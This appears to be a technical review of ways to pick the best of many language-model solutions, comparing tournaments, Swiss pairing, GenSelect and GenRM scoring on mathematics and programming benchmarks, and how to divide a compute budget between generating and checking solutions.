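If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking agrees with all three judgements. In a knockout, the order of matches then decides the winner, because the candidate that skips the first match always wins. For example, if A and B meet first, A advances and then loses to C. In an all-pairs tournament, the three tie with one win each.

A cycle among candidates that are all correct or all wrong doesn't affect whether the chosen answer is right. A cycle that includes both kinds must contain at least one comparison in which the judge preferred a wrong candidate to a correct one, so cycles reduce accuracy only if the judge makes this mistake.

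Some proofs about tournaments rule out cycles by assumption. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey of methods for learning from comparisons, covers a knockout algorithm that finds an item within ε of the best of n with probability 1 − δ. The number of comparisons it needs is proportional to (n/ε²)(1 + log(1/δ)). The proof assumes "strong stochastic transitivity", which means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies this condition, but a language model's judgements may not. The theorems for Chen and colleagues' knockout don't need it, because they only distinguish correct candidates from wrong ones.

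An all-pairs tournament or a league can recover from one misjudged pairing, because a single loss doesn't eliminate a candidate. But it can choose wrongly where a knockout has a guarantee. Chen and colleagues construct an example of each. In both, A is the only correct solution, and the model produces A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%.

| | A beats B | A beats C | B beats C | Average win rate of A, B and C |
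|---|---|---|---|---|
| League fails | 60% | 60% | 90% | 0.58, 0.72, 0.40 |
| League succeeds | 40% | 90% | 50% | 0.72, 0.52, 0.42 |

In the upper row, A beats each rival more often than not, so the knockout theorems apply. B still has the best average because it reliably beats C, the most common opponent. In the lower row, the judge tends to pick B, which is wrong, over A. This breaks the condition for the knockout, but A has the best average. In the GPQA experiments, the league was sometimes more accurate than the knockout and sometimes less, and the differences were mostly small.

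### V1-Infer: spending comparisons on close calls

Singh and colleagues use a variant of the Swiss format called V1-Infer. The developer sets a budget, such as 48 comparisons for 16 candidates, where all pairs would take 120. The algorithm uses the difference between the model's two ratings, which run from 1 to 10, as a measure of confidence. If solutions i and j receive ratings r_i and r_j, their comparison has the weight

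w_ij = max(|r_i − r_j| / 9, τ).

The largest possible difference is 9, so the weight is never more than 1. The constant τ, set to 0.1, ensures that even a tie counts a little. The result v_ij is 1 if i has the higher rating, 0.5 if the ratings are equal, and 0 if i has the lower one. The score of solution i is its weighted win rate,

μ_i = Σ w_ij v_ij / Σ w_ij,

where both sums run over all of its comparisons. Every solution starts with a score of 0.5.

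The algorithm has two phases. The coverage phase continues until every solution has met at least two different opponents. It starts with random pairs, then pairs each solution that has had too few opponents with a new opponent whose score is closest to its own. This prevents a good solution from ending up near the bottom because of one unlucky comparison.

The Swiss phase uses the rest of the budget. The algorithm sorts the solutions by score and works down the list, pairing each with whichever of the next eight has the closest score. If two opponents are equally close, it favors one that the solution hasn't yet been compared with. Pairings can therefore repeat, unlike in a standard Swiss tournament. The algorithm matches close scores because the result of comparing a clear leader with a clear loser is easy to predict, so it adds little information.

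Suppose there are three candidates. A and B meet first, and A wins by 9 to 4, which has a weight of 5/9. C hasn't played yet, so it meets B next and loses by 6 to 7, with a weight of 1/9. Then C meets A and wins by 8 to 6, with a weight of 2/9. The three results form a cycle, and an ordinary count would give each candidate one win and one loss. The weighted scores are

μ_A = (5/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 0.71,

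μ_B = (1/9) / (5/9 + 1/9) = 0.17,

μ_C = (2/9) / (1/9 + 2/9) = 0.67.

A leads because its win was the clearest. If any budget remains, the Swiss phase compares A with C again, since their scores are the closest.

Winning margins affect the ranking, so the outcome is only as reliable as the ratings. If A had beaten B by 9 to 6 instead of 9 to 4, A's score would be 0.60 and C would lead, although every match would have had the same winner. The weights make no difference for undefeated candidates, which score 1 whether they win by one point or by nine. The Swiss phase partly solves this problem by matching candidates with equal scores against each other.

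Win rates have another weakness when opponents aren't random, because they then reflect the choice of opponents as well as the quality of the solution. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Reasoning Arena*, which uses tournaments to train reasoning models and compares each new solution with only the best, the worst and the median of those so far. To correct for the choice of opponents, they fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives more credit for beating a strong opponent. V1-Infer makes no such correction. In its Swiss phase, the leaders mostly meet each other, and a loss to a strong rival lowers a score as much as an equally clear loss to a weak one.

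Singh and colleagues tested V1-Infer's pairing rule on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, using GPT-OSS-20B and a budget of three comparisons per candidate. V1-Infer solved 100 problems (76.3%), and random pairing with the same budget solved 95 (72.5%). A difference of five problems is too small to rule out chance. V1-Infer is also slower when there is enough hardware to run all the comparisons in parallel. With 16 candidates, it can run at most eight comparisons at a time, so its 48 comparisons take at least six rounds, while random pairing could run all 48 at once.

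## Accuracy on competition mathematics: comparison against scoring

The most direct test of comparison against scoring used the same model for both. In July 2025, Toshniwal and colleagues had QwQ-32B write 64 solutions to each of the 256 problems in Comp-Math-24-25 and then judge those solutions in two ways. As a GenRM, it checked one solution at a time. With GenSelect, it read four groups of 16 solutions, picked one from each group, and then chose among the four winners.

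| Method | Accuracy (%) | Problems solved | Share of gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (outputs only a number) | 66.8 | 171 | −9 |
| Majority vote | 68.4 | 175 | 0 |
| GenRM | 69.1 | 177 | 5 |
| GenSelect, one run | 72.1 | 184.6 | 22 |
| GenSelect, vote over eight runs | 73.4 | 188 | 30 |
| Perfect choice | 85.2 | 218 | 100 |

The last column is the share of the 43-problem gap between voting and a perfect choice. The figure for one GenSelect run doesn't match a whole number of problems, so it is probably an average over several runs.

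Scoring candidates with GenRM solved only two more problems than a vote that ignores the reasoning, while GenSelect with eight runs solved 13 more than the vote. But GenSelect missed 30 problems for which at least one of the 64 candidates was correct.

### Could the lead be chance?

GenSelect solved 11 more problems than GenRM. Both methods were tested on the same problems, so only those that exactly one of them solved can show which is better. If the methods were equally good, each of these problems would be equally likely to be solved by either one. McNemar's test uses this assumption to calculate a p-value, the probability that two equally good methods would split these problems at least this unevenly. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

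The p-value depends on how often the methods disagreed, which Toshniwal and colleagues didn't report. The table shows some of the possibilities.

| Only GenSelect correct | Only GenRM correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 13 | 2 | 0.007 |
| 18 | 7 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.06 |
| 41 | 30 | 0.24 |

The lead is significant if the methods disagreed on 25 problems or fewer, and borderline if they disagreed on slightly more. The bottom row is the extreme case because GenSelect missed only 30 of the solvable problems, so GenRM can't have solved more than 30 that GenSelect missed. It is quite possible that two methods that work so differently disagreed on 29 problems, about one in eight of the 218 solvable ones.

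A single run of GenSelect has a smaller lead, just under eight problems on average. A lead of eight is statistically significant only if the methods' results differed on at most 12 problems.

The evidence that GenSelect beats voting is a little stronger. Its 13-problem lead with eight runs is significant as long as the two methods disagree on no more than 37 problems. GenRM's two-problem lead over voting can't be significant, because even if the methods disagreed on only those two problems, p would be 0.5. Drawing new candidates can also change the voting score by two problems. When Moshkov and colleagues tested QwQ-32B in April 2025 with the same sampling settings, voting over 64 samples solved 173 problems, two fewer than in July.

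### How many checks did GenRM have?

GenSelect beat GenRM with fewer calls to the model. One run takes five calls per problem and eight runs take 40. GenRM needs 64 calls to check each candidate once, and Toshniwal and colleagues sampled "multiple verifications" of each, so it made at least 128. The two methods are closer in the amount of text they process, because each GenSelect call in the first round covers 16 solutions. Eight runs process 544 summaries, slightly more than GenRM would with eight checks per candidate.

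The exact number of checks matters because a score based on very few of them is crude. Suppose 40 of the 64 candidates are wrong, each wrong candidate passes a check 60% of the time, and the score is the share of checks passed. On average, about 14 wrong candidates would get a perfect score with two checks each, but fewer than one would with eight. If GenRM had only two or three checks per candidate, the experiment mostly shows that making many comparisons works better than scoring each candidate a few times.

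It is also unclear how the team turned GenRM's scores into a choice, though their wording suggests that they took the top-scoring solution. Weighted voting, which they preferred for the discriminative reward model, would also have used how many candidates gave each answer, as a GenSelect selector can. GenSelect may therefore have gained some of the 11 problems by counting answers rather than comparing the reasoning. A GenRM with weighted voting and a stated number of checks, perhaps 8 or 32, would have been a stronger baseline.

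### Most of the gains are on HMMT

Toshniwal and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-0528, a stronger open-weight reasoning model. The final results used groups of eight and a vote over 32 runs. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 84.0% with voting to 87.1% with GenSelect, a gain of eight problems. QwQ-32B reached 73.0% in this setup, one problem fewer than with eight runs and groups of 16.

The next table breaks these results down by competition. It also includes the four models that Moshkov and colleagues trained to solve problems and select solutions, using solutions written with the help of Python code. Each cell gives the number of problems solved by voting over 64 candidates, then the number solved when the same model selects a solution.

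| Model | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | AIME 2025 (30 problems) | HMMT (196 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 26 → 27 | 23 → 22 | 126 → 138 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 → 28 | 26 → 27 | 161 → 168 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 25 → 25 | 21 → 21 | 119 → 122 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-7B | 25 → 26 | 23 → 23 | 130 → 134 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-14B | 26 → 26 | 23 → 23 | 139 → 142 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-32B | 28 → 28 | 23 → 24 | 139 → 144 |

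Across the six models, selection gained 34 problems on HMMT and three on AIME. HMMT has more than three times as many problems, but that explains only part of the difference. At the same rate of improvement, the six models would have gained about ten problems on AIME. The models were all tested on the same 60 AIME problems, so a few unusual ones could have a large effect on that total.

One likely reason is that voting had already solved most of the AIME problems it could, especially in 2024. Voting may also have been at a disadvantage on HMMT, where answers can be fractions or expressions with roots, while AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If the software counted √12 and 2√3 as different answers, it would split the votes for a correct answer, but a selector that reads the solutions can treat them as equal.

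GenSelect also improved the scores of the four OpenMath-Nemotron models on harder questions. Moshkov and colleagues tested them on 975 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many subjects. The 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 12.5% to 15.7%, or about 31 more correct answers. The three smaller models gained between 0.7 and 2.6 percentage points.

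For both QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-0528, voting accounted for most of the improvement over a single sample. DeepSeek went from 71.2% with one sample to 84.0% with voting, and GenSelect added another 3.1 points. QwQ-32B gained 8.4 points from voting and another 4.6 from GenSelect.

Smaller models often gain nothing from selecting among their own solutions unless developers train them to do it. In the 2026 follow-up by Toshniwal and colleagues, a prompted Qwen3-4B choosing among eight of its own solutions matched voting on AIME 2024 and HMMT 2025 (80.0% and 50.0%) and did slightly worse on AIME 2025 (71.3% against 72.6%). Qwen3-8B beat voting on all three, but by less than two problems on each. Scoring with a trained verifier can also beat a small selector, as *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

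Except for the QwQ-32B experiment and that last study, these results compare GenSelect with voting, not with a judge that scores solutions. Moshkov and colleagues report that comparing solutions beat judging them in isolation in early experiments, but they give no figures. The direct comparison with GenRM covers one model and one set of candidates, so other teams would need to test whether the result holds more generally.

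### An earlier test by the Qwen team

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of judging six months before the GenSelect paper. Its lead author, Zhenru Zhang, isn't the Zhang who introduced GenRM. The paper, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is mainly about reward models that grade each step of a solution, but an appendix reports how well ordinary language models choose among eight candidates.

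In the pointwise version, the judge marked each step as correct or incorrect, and the team chose the solution with the highest share of correct steps. In the pairwise version, the judge ran the candidates through a knockout tournament of seven comparisons. The judges were Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and QwQ-32B-Preview, the predecessor of QwQ-32B. The averages below cover seven test sets, ranging from grade-school problems to university science. Of these, OlympiadBench contains the hardest competition problems.

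| Candidates from | Judge | Average, scoring (%) | Average, comparing (%) | OlympiadBench, scoring (%) | OlympiadBench, comparing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | QwQ-32B-Preview | 65.3 | 67.6 | 46.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 65.5 | 66.6 | 43.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | QwQ-32B-Preview | 68.9 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 69.0 | 67.7 | 48.9 | 50.1 |

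Comparing answers had a higher average than scoring them one by one in three of the four cases. In the fourth, its average was lower mainly because of two sets of science and engineering questions. On OlympiadBench and MATH, comparing was better in all four cases. The reasoning model benefited more, gaining about four points on OlympiadBench with each set of candidates, while the ordinary model gained between one and two.

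Scoring on its own had a lower average than majority voting in all four cases. Majority voting averaged 66.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model's candidates and 70.2% for the larger model's. The scoring rule was part of the reason, because it gives 100% to every solution without a detected error, so all of those solutions tie for first place. Each solution was also checked only once.

The discriminative reward model Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B averaged 68.9% and 70.8% on these candidates, better than any of these judges, although it had done worse than voting in the GenSelect experiment. Here it was scoring solutions from its own model family, which supports Toshniwal and colleagues' explanation that it failed on QwQ-32B's solutions because they were unlike its training data. A scorer trained on similar solutions can therefore do better than a model that compares solutions without being trained for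 the task.

### Rating solutions alone and in pairs

Singh and colleagues compared the two methods under more closely matched conditions. The same model wrote the solutions and rated them from 1 to 10, either one at a time or in pairs. V1-Infer, the pairwise method, had a budget of up to three comparisons per candidate. The table lists its lead over one-at-a-time scoring, with 16 candidates for each problem (8 for SWE-bench Lite).

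| Test set | Problems | Model | Lead (points) | Lead (problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 30 | GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0 | 3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 30 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.7 | 2 |
| CodeContests | 165 | GPT-OSS-20B | 7.3 | 12 |
| CodeContests | 165 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.7 | 11 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 279 | GPT-OSS-20B | 8.6 | 24 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 279 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4.3 | 12 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0 | 15 |

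The mathematics results are weak evidence by themselves. A ten-point difference on this version of HMMT is three problems, and even if the pointwise judge got no problem right that the pairwise judge got wrong, p would be 0.25. Both judges also had instructions to grade only the final answer and to use the reasoning only to decide whether to trust that answer. Two candidates with the same answer should therefore get the same rating, even if their solutions are very different.

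The programming results are more convincing because the test sets are larger and comparing beats scoring on every one. The most realistic set, SWE-bench Lite, contains real bug reports from Python projects. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to choose among eight proposed fixes without running them or seeing the rest of the code. Taking the first fix solved 26.3% of the problems, scoring solved 28.3% and comparing solved 33.3%. Choosing well matters more here than in short-answer mathematics because correct programs can differ from one another, which rules out majority voting.

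The pairwise judge still gave each candidate up to six ratings on average, while the pointwise judge gave one. Singh and colleagues also ran a test that allowed each method 64 model calls. On the programming sets, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 33% with pointwise judging and 45% with pairwise judging. But the pointwise method used its extra calls to write 16 more candidates, and each candidate again received one rating. Rating the original 16 candidates three times each would have used the same number of calls and directly addressed the noise in single ratings.

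Singh and colleagues also tested both judges on AIME 2025 by adding them to Recursive Self-Aggregation, in which a model repeatedly merges groups of solutions into new ones. After every two rounds of merging, the judge ranked the 16 current solutions and the team kept the best eight. With the pairwise judge, accuracy reached 90% early and settled at 93.3%, or 28 of the 30 problems. Merging alone took longer to reach a similar result. Progress was slower with the pointwise judge than with no judge.

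### Training both kinds of judge

Most judges in the tests so far had no special training for the task. Singh and colleagues also trained one judge of each kind, using programming problems. Their method, V1-PairRL, uses reinforcement learning to train a single model both to write solutions and to rate them in pairs. V1-PointRL is the same except that the model rates one solution at a time.

In both methods, the rating becomes a number v between 0 and 1, and the correct value y is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for rating one solution is

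reward = 1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise.

The pairwise judge's reward is the average of the rewards for its two ratings. If it rates a correct program 0.9 and a wrong one 0.3, it gets 0.9 for the first and nothing for the second, because 0.3 is past the 0.2 cutoff. The average is 0.45. The cutoff prevents a model from getting a safe reward by rating everything 0.5.

A model trained both to write programs and to judge them could also earn rewards by writing empty or obviously wrong programs, which are easy to judge correctly. V1-PairRL prevents this by using only pairs with at least one correct program.

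Both models started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and generated eight replies per problem during training, four to write solutions and four to judge them. When each model chose among 16 of its own solutions, V1-PairRL scored 6.5 points higher than the other model on LiveCodeBench v5 (53.9% against 47.4%), 6.8 points higher on LiveCodeBench v6 and 7.3 points higher on CodeContests.

However, these figures combine better selection with better solutions. On CodeContests, V1-PairRL was already about six points ahead of V1-PointRL with a single sample, so most of its 7.3-point lead there may come from better solutions. The single-sample gap was smaller on the other two sets, so comparison could account for more of the lead on those. The pairwise model again had more ratings per solution at test time. Singh and colleagues didn't repeat this training with mathematics problems, so we can't tell from their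 results whether a trained GenRM would catch up with GenSelect on HMMT.

### Comparing with and without specific criteria

The newest matched test, by Guan and Du, suggests that the criteria a judge uses can matter more than whether it compares solutions. They had Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.2 write eight solutions to each of 150 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 and 93 recent HMMT problems. Smaller models from the same families then judged the solutions, using five prompts that each focused on one aspect, such as domain knowledge or edge cases. In one condition, the models used each prompt to approve or reject solutions one at a time, and the solution with the most approvals won. In another, they used the same prompts to compare solutions in a knockout tournament.

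A third condition kept the knockout but replaced the aspects with the general question of which solution was better, asked five times per pairing. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Candidates and test set | Majority vote | Separate approval, by aspect | Comparison, general question | Comparison, by aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, AIME (150) | 145 | 145 | 143 | 147 |
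| Gemini-3.1-Pro, HMMT (93) | 47 | 47 | 46 | 51 |
| GPT-5.2, AIME (150) | 99 | 117 | 104 | 124 |
| GPT-5.2, HMMT (93) | 25 | 34 | 29 | 37 |

When both methods used the same aspects, comparing solutions beat approving them separately by two to seven problems. Guan and Du calculated 95% confidence intervals for these differences by repeatedly resampling the problems. Only the interval for GPT-5.2 on AIME, from 1.3 to 10.7 percentage points, lies entirely above zero. Comparing also used more computation, with 70 calls per problem against 40 for separate approval, and each of its calls included two solutions.

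General comparison did worse than separate approval by aspect in every row, and by 13 problems for GPT-5.2 on AIME. So a developer can lose accuracy by switching from careful, specific scoring to a vague request for the better solution. The original GenSelect prompt, with its three stages, is more specific than such a request. The experiment doesn't show whether general comparison is worse than general scoring, because it didn't test separate scoring without aspects.

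GPT-5.2 scored 66% on AIME with voting, which is low for a model of its generation, so it probably ran with little extended reasoning. The larger gains in those rows may therefore not hold when the model uses more reasoning.

### Where these competitions stand in late 2026

AIME is no longer much of a test of selection when the model is strong. When Guan and Du increased the number of candidates to 16, their tournament solved all but one of the 150 AIME problems with Gemini-3.1-Pro, and that one had no correct candidate. HMMT still left some room for better selection, because the same tournament missed six problems that had a correct candidate. Another 32 problems had no correct candidate.

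MathArena, the platform from which Singh and colleagues took their AIME and HMMT problems, has retired its competition benchmarks. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues explain in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) that models had become too good at them. The platform now uses questions based on recent research papers, on which the best overall score rose from just under 20% (GPT-5) to 80.6% (GPT-6.1 Sol) in about a year.

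ArXivMath, one of the new benchmarks, would be a good place to repeat the experiment with GenRM and GenSelect. Its questions have a single final answer, as AIME's do, but come from new research results, many of which settle open problems. The benchmark had 157 active questions in the latest version of the paper, so a lead of five percentage points would be about eight questions.

The newest models may also make selection easier by marking uncertain answers as guesses. GPT-6.1 Sol presented all its wrong answers to the August 2026 ArXivMath questions as guesses. If it rarely does this with correct answers, a developer could discard the guesses before a judge scores or compares the rest.

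## Stability across inference settings and the division of compute

GenSelect's 11-problem lead over GenRM came from a single setup, in which QwQ-32B read groups of 16 summaries and repeated the selection eight times. A developer with a different model or a smaller budget needs to know whether the lead would hold. Toshniwal and colleagues describe GenSelect's performance as "relatively stable across different inference setups", but they tested this only by varying the group size, with one run and with eight.

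| | Pairs | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run (%) | 72.1 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.1 |
| Vote over eight runs (%) | 73.4 | 73.0 | 73.4 | 73.4 |

With one run, accuracy differed by half a percentage point, or 1.3 of the 256 problems, between the best and worst group sizes. With eight runs, 187 problems were solved with groups of four and 188 with each of the other sizes.

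Large groups make each choice harder but need fewer rounds, and for QwQ-32B the two effects seem to have cancelled out. One run solved about 85% of the problems that had a correct candidate. If each of those problems had exactly one, the selector would have needed a success rate of 97% per comparison with pairs, which take six rounds, but only 92% with groups of 16, which take two. (Many problems had several correct candidates, so the actual rates were probably lower.)

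Since accuracy hardly changed with group size, developers can choose the size based on compute. Eight tournaments with groups of 16 took 40 calls to the model and solved 188 problems, while a single tournament with pairs took 63 calls and solved about 185.

### What the test left out

The test used one model, one pool of 64 candidates per problem and one prompt. The results don't show what would happen with a fresh set of candidates, a reworded prompt or a weaker selector. They also don't show whether the same problems were solved at all four group sizes, since equal totals can come from different problems.

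Even for group size, the test could have missed a modest effect. If the results for two group sizes differed on 10 of the 256 problems, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. A true difference of two points, nearly half of GenSelect's lead over GenRM, could then easily go unnoticed.

Toshniwal and colleagues tested GenRM in only one configuration, so their study gives no evidence that GenRM is less stable than GenSelect. A comparable test would have varied the number of checks per candidate. Other work has found that a pointwise judge's verdicts depend heavily on its prompt, but the GenSelect paper didn't test whether GenSelect is less sensitive to its own prompt.

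The choice of selector matters more than group size. When Toshniwal and colleagues prompted three Qwen3 models as selectors in their 2026 follow-up, the largest was 17 points more accurate than the smallest on the same AIME 2024 solutions. The larger models were also more consistent. Scores typically varied between runs by 6.9 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 4.3 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.4 for the 8-billion-parameter model. On a 30-problem test, 6.9 points is about two problems and 2.4 points is less than one.

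### Why an earlier report called GenSelect unstable

Three months before the GenSelect paper, Moshkov and colleagues reported that GenSelect "becomes unstable" with more than 32 candidates. They kept the group size at 16 and varied the number of candidates, whereas the GenSelect paper kept the number of candidates at 64 and varied the group size. Their selector was a 14-billion-parameter model trained to write short comparisons, while the GenSelect paper used QwQ-32B with its long reasoning.

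The procedure probably explains much of the instability. Moshkov and colleagues used random draws of 16 candidates instead of a knockout, and in this test they took a majority vote over only eight draws. With more than 16 candidates, a rare correct solution may be missing from most draws. The table shows the case where only one candidate is correct.

| Candidates | Average number of draws that include the correct one | Chance that it is in at least five of the eight draws (%) |
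|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 100 |
| 32 | 4 | 36 |
| 64 | 2 | 3 |

A correct answer can win with fewer than five votes if the wrong answers are scattered, but it gets no votes from draws that leave it out. If only one of 64 candidates is correct, it has a 10% chance of appearing in no draw and an 11% chance of appearing in four or more. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on luck, more than with the 64 draws the team used for its main results.

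A knockout avoids this problem because it includes every candidate. The later results suggest that it works well with 64 candidates, but neither paper compares the two procedures on the same candidates. The later paper also tested no groups larger than 16. Moshkov and colleagues found diminishing returns as prompts became very long, so a model that can fit 64 summaries in one prompt might not choose among them as well as it does in smaller groups.

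### More solutions or more selections?

A developer with a fixed number of calls could use them all to generate solutions and take a majority vote, or save some for selection. Toshniwal and colleagues compared a majority vote over 2N solutions with N selections over N solutions. The table gives the number of Comp-Math-24-25 problems solved.

| Model | N | Total calls | 2N solutions, then a vote | N solutions, then N selections |
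|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4 | 8 | 212 (82.8%) | 211 (82.4%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8 | 16 | 216 (84.4%) | 220 (85.9%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 16 | 32 | 216 (84.4%) | 223 (87.1%) |
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 8 | 170 (66.4%) | 178 (69.5%) |
| QwQ-32B | 8 | 16 | 171 (66.8%) | 178 (69.5%) |
| QwQ-32B | 16 | 32 | 174 (68.0%) | 184 (71.9%) |

Selection was ahead in five of the six comparisons. Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that a small compute budget for the stronger model should go entirely to generating solutions, but this conclusion depends on a difference of one problem.

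Voting did poorly here because adding solutions had almost stopped helping. Each model solved four more problems with a vote over 32 solutions than with a vote over 8. QwQ-32B solved 175 problems with a vote over 64 solutions, which took 64 calls, and 178 with four solutions and four selections, which took eight.

### Why equal calls don't mean equal cost

The comparison is based on the number of calls, but selecting a solution is quite different from generating one. To generate a solution, the model reads a short problem and may write more than 10,000 tokens, whereas to select one, it may first have to read 16 summaries of up to 2,048 tokens each. Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, so reading 16 summaries of the maximum length could alone take as much computation as writing about three solutions of 11,000 tokens, although reading is much faster.

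The length of the reply also matters. QwQ-32B may write as much for one selection as for one solution, while the selectors that Moshkov and colleagues trained to write short comparisons should be much faster. The count also leaves out summarising the candidates, which takes an extra call per candidate if a separate model writes the summaries.

Selection adds delay even when it uses no more compute than generating extra solutions, because it can't start until the solutions are finished. With enough hardware, 2N solutions can be generated at the same time, whereas N solutions and N selections need at least two stages. Toshniwal and colleagues acknowledge this but give no timings. A pointwise judge can check each solution as soon as it is complete, but an N-way selector has to wait for the slowest one in its group. *CoBa* (2026), which describes a system for deciding when to sample, verify or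 stop, measures each action by tokens, model calls, delay, and tokens weighted by model size.

### What pointwise checking costs

Researchers have studied the cost of GenRM in more detail. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared it with majority voting at equal compute. If a model writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost is

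C = S(1 + λV),

where one unit is the cost of writing one solution. Voting has V = 0, so its cost is S. The formula counts only the tokens the model writes. This is reasonable for GenRM, which reads one solution at a time, but it would underestimate the cost of GenSelect.

The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned to check solutions, on 128 MATH problems. With 32 checks per solution, GenRM needed a quarter as many solutions as voting to reach the same accuracy. But the checks were up to twice as long as the solutions, so if generating one solution takes one unit of compute, a solution with its checks took 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units. Four such solutions used 260 units, slightly more than a vote over 256 solutions. When both methods had the same small compute budget, voting was more accurate. GenRM needed eight times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as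 much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%.

The results were similar for QwQ-32B, which also checked its own solutions without special training. On AIME 2025, GenRM needed four times the compute to match voting and 16 times to gain 2.5%, which is less than one problem out of 30. By contrast, QwQ-32B beat voting by seven to ten problems out of 256 in the GenSelect experiment when it divided its calls equally between solutions and selections.

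This is probably the best available evidence that comparison uses limited compute better than scoring. It is indirect, because the test problems differ and the GenSelect experiment counted calls, not tokens. Singhi and colleagues also returned the top-scoring solution every time, and weighted voting might have made better use of the same checks.

Better judges reduce the compute needed. The fine-tuned Llama model needed up to 16 times less compute than the untrained version to reach the same accuracy. GenRM also helped more on harder problems. On AIME 2024, it nearly doubled the fine-tuned model's accuracy compared with voting, though at 256 times the compute.

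Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, measured computation and running time on AIME 2025 with Heimdall, the verifier trained by Shi and Jin, as the judge. Checking each of 32 solutions a single time took over 50% more computation than writing them. The table gives average times per problem on one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor.

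| Candidates | Writing the solutions (s) | Checking each twice with Heimdall (s) | Scoring with a small discriminative model (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 552 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 288 | 657 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 783 | 1,826 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 2,816 | 6,669 | 3.32 |

Writing four solutions took only slightly longer than writing one, because the processor could work on them in parallel. Adding a round of checks increased the time much more, even for a single candidate.

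Choosing the solution that the discriminative model scored highest out of 32 gave 60.8% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for a majority vote. Combining the model's scores with the number of candidates that gave each answer raised accuracy to 69.1%, for about 2% more computation than voting. The gain over voting is less than one problem out of 30.

Montgomery and colleagues report that this combination beat Heimdall at every time budget below 22.5 minutes, by up to 15.3 percentage points. The largest gap is weak evidence about the quality of the judges, because it occurred at 13.8 minutes, when Heimdall had few candidates to choose from. Heimdall takes 13.9 minutes to write two solutions and check both twice, so it had at most two candidates, while the combination had time for 16. At 15.7 minutes, when Heimdall had time for about four candidates, the gap was only 2.8 points. With enough time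 for many candidates, Heimdall was more accurate.

### How to split a budget

Singhi and colleagues also estimated how to divide a growing compute budget, C, between solutions and checks. For the fine-tuned Llama model, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution to C^0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split has about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks per solution. The exponents differed for two other models, but the best number of solutions grew faster than the best number of checks per solution for all three.

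A rule like this may not work with other judges or problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) adapted it to a set of eight language-model judges. Each check used a randomly chosen judge, and a solution passed if most of its checks approved it. The system then returned a random solution from those that passed. The table shows how far each way of splitting the budget fell below the split that proved best in hindsight, when a check uses as much of the budget as a solution.

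| Rule | Loss on MATH-500 (points) | Loss on GPQA (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One check per solution | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine checks per solution | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Split chosen from a labelled pilot | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Extra checks were useless on MATH-500 because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. At least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Suppose a share p of the solutions to a problem are correct, and the judges accept a share T of the correct ones and F of the wrong ones. However many solutions the model writes, the accuracy of this system can't exceed

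pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

On MATH-500, going from one check to nine raised the share of correct solutions accepted (T) from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the share of wrong solutions accepted (F) from 50.7% to 53.4%. If a quarter of the solutions are correct, the limit falls slightly, from 38.0% to 37.3%. On GPQA, nine checks accepted more of the correct solutions and fewer of the wrong ones, and accuracy with 64 solutions per problem rose by 4.8 points.

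Iyengar's pilot-based method measures these rates on a sample of problems with known answers and calculates which split should work best. The best split also depends on prices. In a programming test, always using the strongest model was best if all models had the same price per token, but not if the price rose in proportion to model size.

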